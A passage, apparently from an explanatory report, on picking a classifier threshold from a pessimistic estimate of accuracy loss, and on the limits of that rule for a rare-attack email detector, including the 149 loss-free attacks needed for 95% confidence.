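where s is the standard deviation of d and n is the number of items. The left side is a pessimistic estimate of the change in accuracy. In one of their tests, a threshold of 0.9 lost exactly 2 points on 100 items, which would be acceptable on its face, but the pessimistic estimate was a loss of 4.3 points, so the rule chose 0.95. In simulations with about 100 labels, this rule reduced the chance of losing more than 2 points from about 45% to 5%.

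An email detector would need to apply the rule to attacks alone, because attacks are so rare that missing all of them barely lowers overall accuracy. The formula also fails when the labeled attacks produce no losses, because s is then zero and the pessimistic estimate is no loss at all, even though zero losses in 100 attacks is compatible with a true loss of 3%. Ruling out a loss above 2% with 95% confidence takes 149 attacks without a loss, and the result holds only for attacks like those tested.
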